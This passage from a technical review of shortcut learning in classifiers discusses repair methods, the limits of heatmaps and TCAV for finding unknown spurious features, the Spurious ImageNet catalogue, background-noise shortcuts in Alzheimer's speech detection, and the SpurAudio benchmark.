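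After CFKD, accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.3%, and the boundary closely followed the square's brightness. This gain is good evidence that the background had mattered, because the added pictures mainly changed the background and the test used new pictures from balanced groups. The evidence would be weaker if adding unrelated pictures helped as much.

CFKD failed on the one-sided tissue images. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The hospital still appears to have mattered, since three other repairs raised average accuracy to between 81.0% and 81.8%. The counterfactuals looked plausible to the researchers, who couldn't find what was wrong with them.

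A repair can also fail because researchers choose the wrong version of it. The validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so a classifier could do well on them by chance. On the smiling faces, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC settings with SpRAy labels would have done about as well as the best setting with true labels. But a different setting did best on the validation images, and it reached only 57.0%.

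Another limitation of group accuracy is that researchers can calculate it only for a shortcut they have already named. In the two-sided tissue data, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that by chance appeared in only one class. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped images by background colour. The test counted both as failures, although the classifier may have used them. Nobody had labels for the bar or the background colour, so researchers could not tell whether each was a false alarm or a real shortcut, whereas they could for DiDAE's planted water jet.

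Planted shortcuts are also usually simpler than natural ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds on water, from those that arise when people collect the data, such as a photographer's tag. Planted tags and brightness levels imitate the second kind. Gender and habitat each combine many properties, and SpRAy's failure on gender suggests that a method that detects a planted tag may still miss shortcuts like these.

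### Users who do not suspect the shortcut

A person checking a classifier often doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of the training images.

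The researchers used boundary crossings to establish whether each network actually relied on the shortcut. They added the planted signal to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then tested whether explanations could distinguish the two kinds of network. The table covers four heatmap methods, all applied to images with the tag. It gives the similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. A high value correctly indicates a shortcut in the shortcut network but is a false alarm in the normal one.

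| Heatmap method | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when a network relied on it, but nearly as strongly when the network did not. On the dog photographs, plain gradients marked it more strongly for the normal network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

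The tag is harder to detect when the user has only images without it, because a heatmap cannot mark what is absent. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps on such images and concluded that the differences would not alert a user to the tag. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in its list of concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the list contained only medical concepts, its scores for the two networks were statistically indistinguishable.

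Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. "Influential examples" are the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Median rating | Not told, normal | Not told, shortcut | Told, normal | Told, shortcut |
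|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut classifier. Heatmaps and TCAV raised some doubt among people who had not been warned, lowering their rating of it by a point. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the normal classifier, so they seem to raise general suspicion more than they help people detect shortcuts.

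*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, so their study leaves open whether users who don't suspect a shortcut would do better with them. A counterfactual search can at least add a tag to an image that lacks one.

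### A catalogue of natural shortcuts in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts already present in ImageNet instead of planting their own. They split a network's features into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and identified suspicious components using pictures of what each one responds to. They counted a feature as harmful only if its presence alone could make the network predict the class. They used the confirmed features to build Spurious ImageNet, a dataset for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on them, and introduced SpuFix, a repair that needs no extra labels or retraining.

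This criterion tests the classifier's decision directly, so a feature that only co-occurs with the class in the training data doesn't meet it. It can miss shortcuts that work only together with the object. In the three-class example, an image with a tag and no horse shape gets logits of 3 for "horse", 4 for "car" and 5 for "dog". So the tag alone doesn't lead to a "horse" prediction, although it determined whether the image with s = 1.5 was classified as "horse" or "car".

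The criterion can also make a shortcut look more important than it is, as with the empty railway track in the DiDAE test. This is because an ImageNet classifier has to assign one of 1,000 classes to a picture even when it contains none of them.

### Silence and background sounds

Speech recordings provide a medical case with a natural shortcut. In the Pitt corpus, people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers describe a picture during recorded interviews. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) became suspicious when a speech network detected the disease with 97.2% accuracy, because results on comparable recordings were around 80%. They trained networks on different parts of the recordings, before and after removing steady noise and equalising the volume, and did the same with a Mandarin dataset.

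| Part used | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silences | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

The silences contained no speech, and the researchers had joined them to hide the length of individual pauses. The background noise must therefore have differed between patients and volunteers. Cleaning barely changed the Mandarin results, so it probably did not remove real signs of the disease.

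But the networks in the last row were trained only on silence. Their accuracy shows that the noise predicts the diagnosis, much as a probe shows that features encode a concept. It doesn't show whether a network trained on speech relies on the noise. Another experiment comes closer to testing that. Liu and colleagues trained a network only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may talk differently to patients, but the lower Mandarin figure suggests that this explains only part of the result.

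*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) planted shortcuts in audio by mixing sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. A classifier saw a few labelled examples of each class, then labelled new sounds with either the same backgrounds as the examples or different ones. Swapping the backgrounds reduced accuracy for nearly every method. Accuracy on sounds with no background fell between the two, which suggests that the classifiers used the background and were not only confused by the noise.

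The size of the loss depended heavily on the classifier head. All the heads used the same frozen encoder, CLAP, and five examples per class. A head that picks the class with the nearest average fell 8.3 points, from 95.3% to 87.0%. Another head fell 13.7 points, and Proto-LP fell only 1.8. To explain the differences, Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a new background mainly changes the length of a feature vector and leaves its direction nearly the same, so heads that ignore length should lose less. Their results only partly support this, because a head that compares directions alone lost 8.7 points, slightly more than the nearest-average head. Proto-LP labels all the new sounds together and can use how they cluster, which may matter more than ignoring length.
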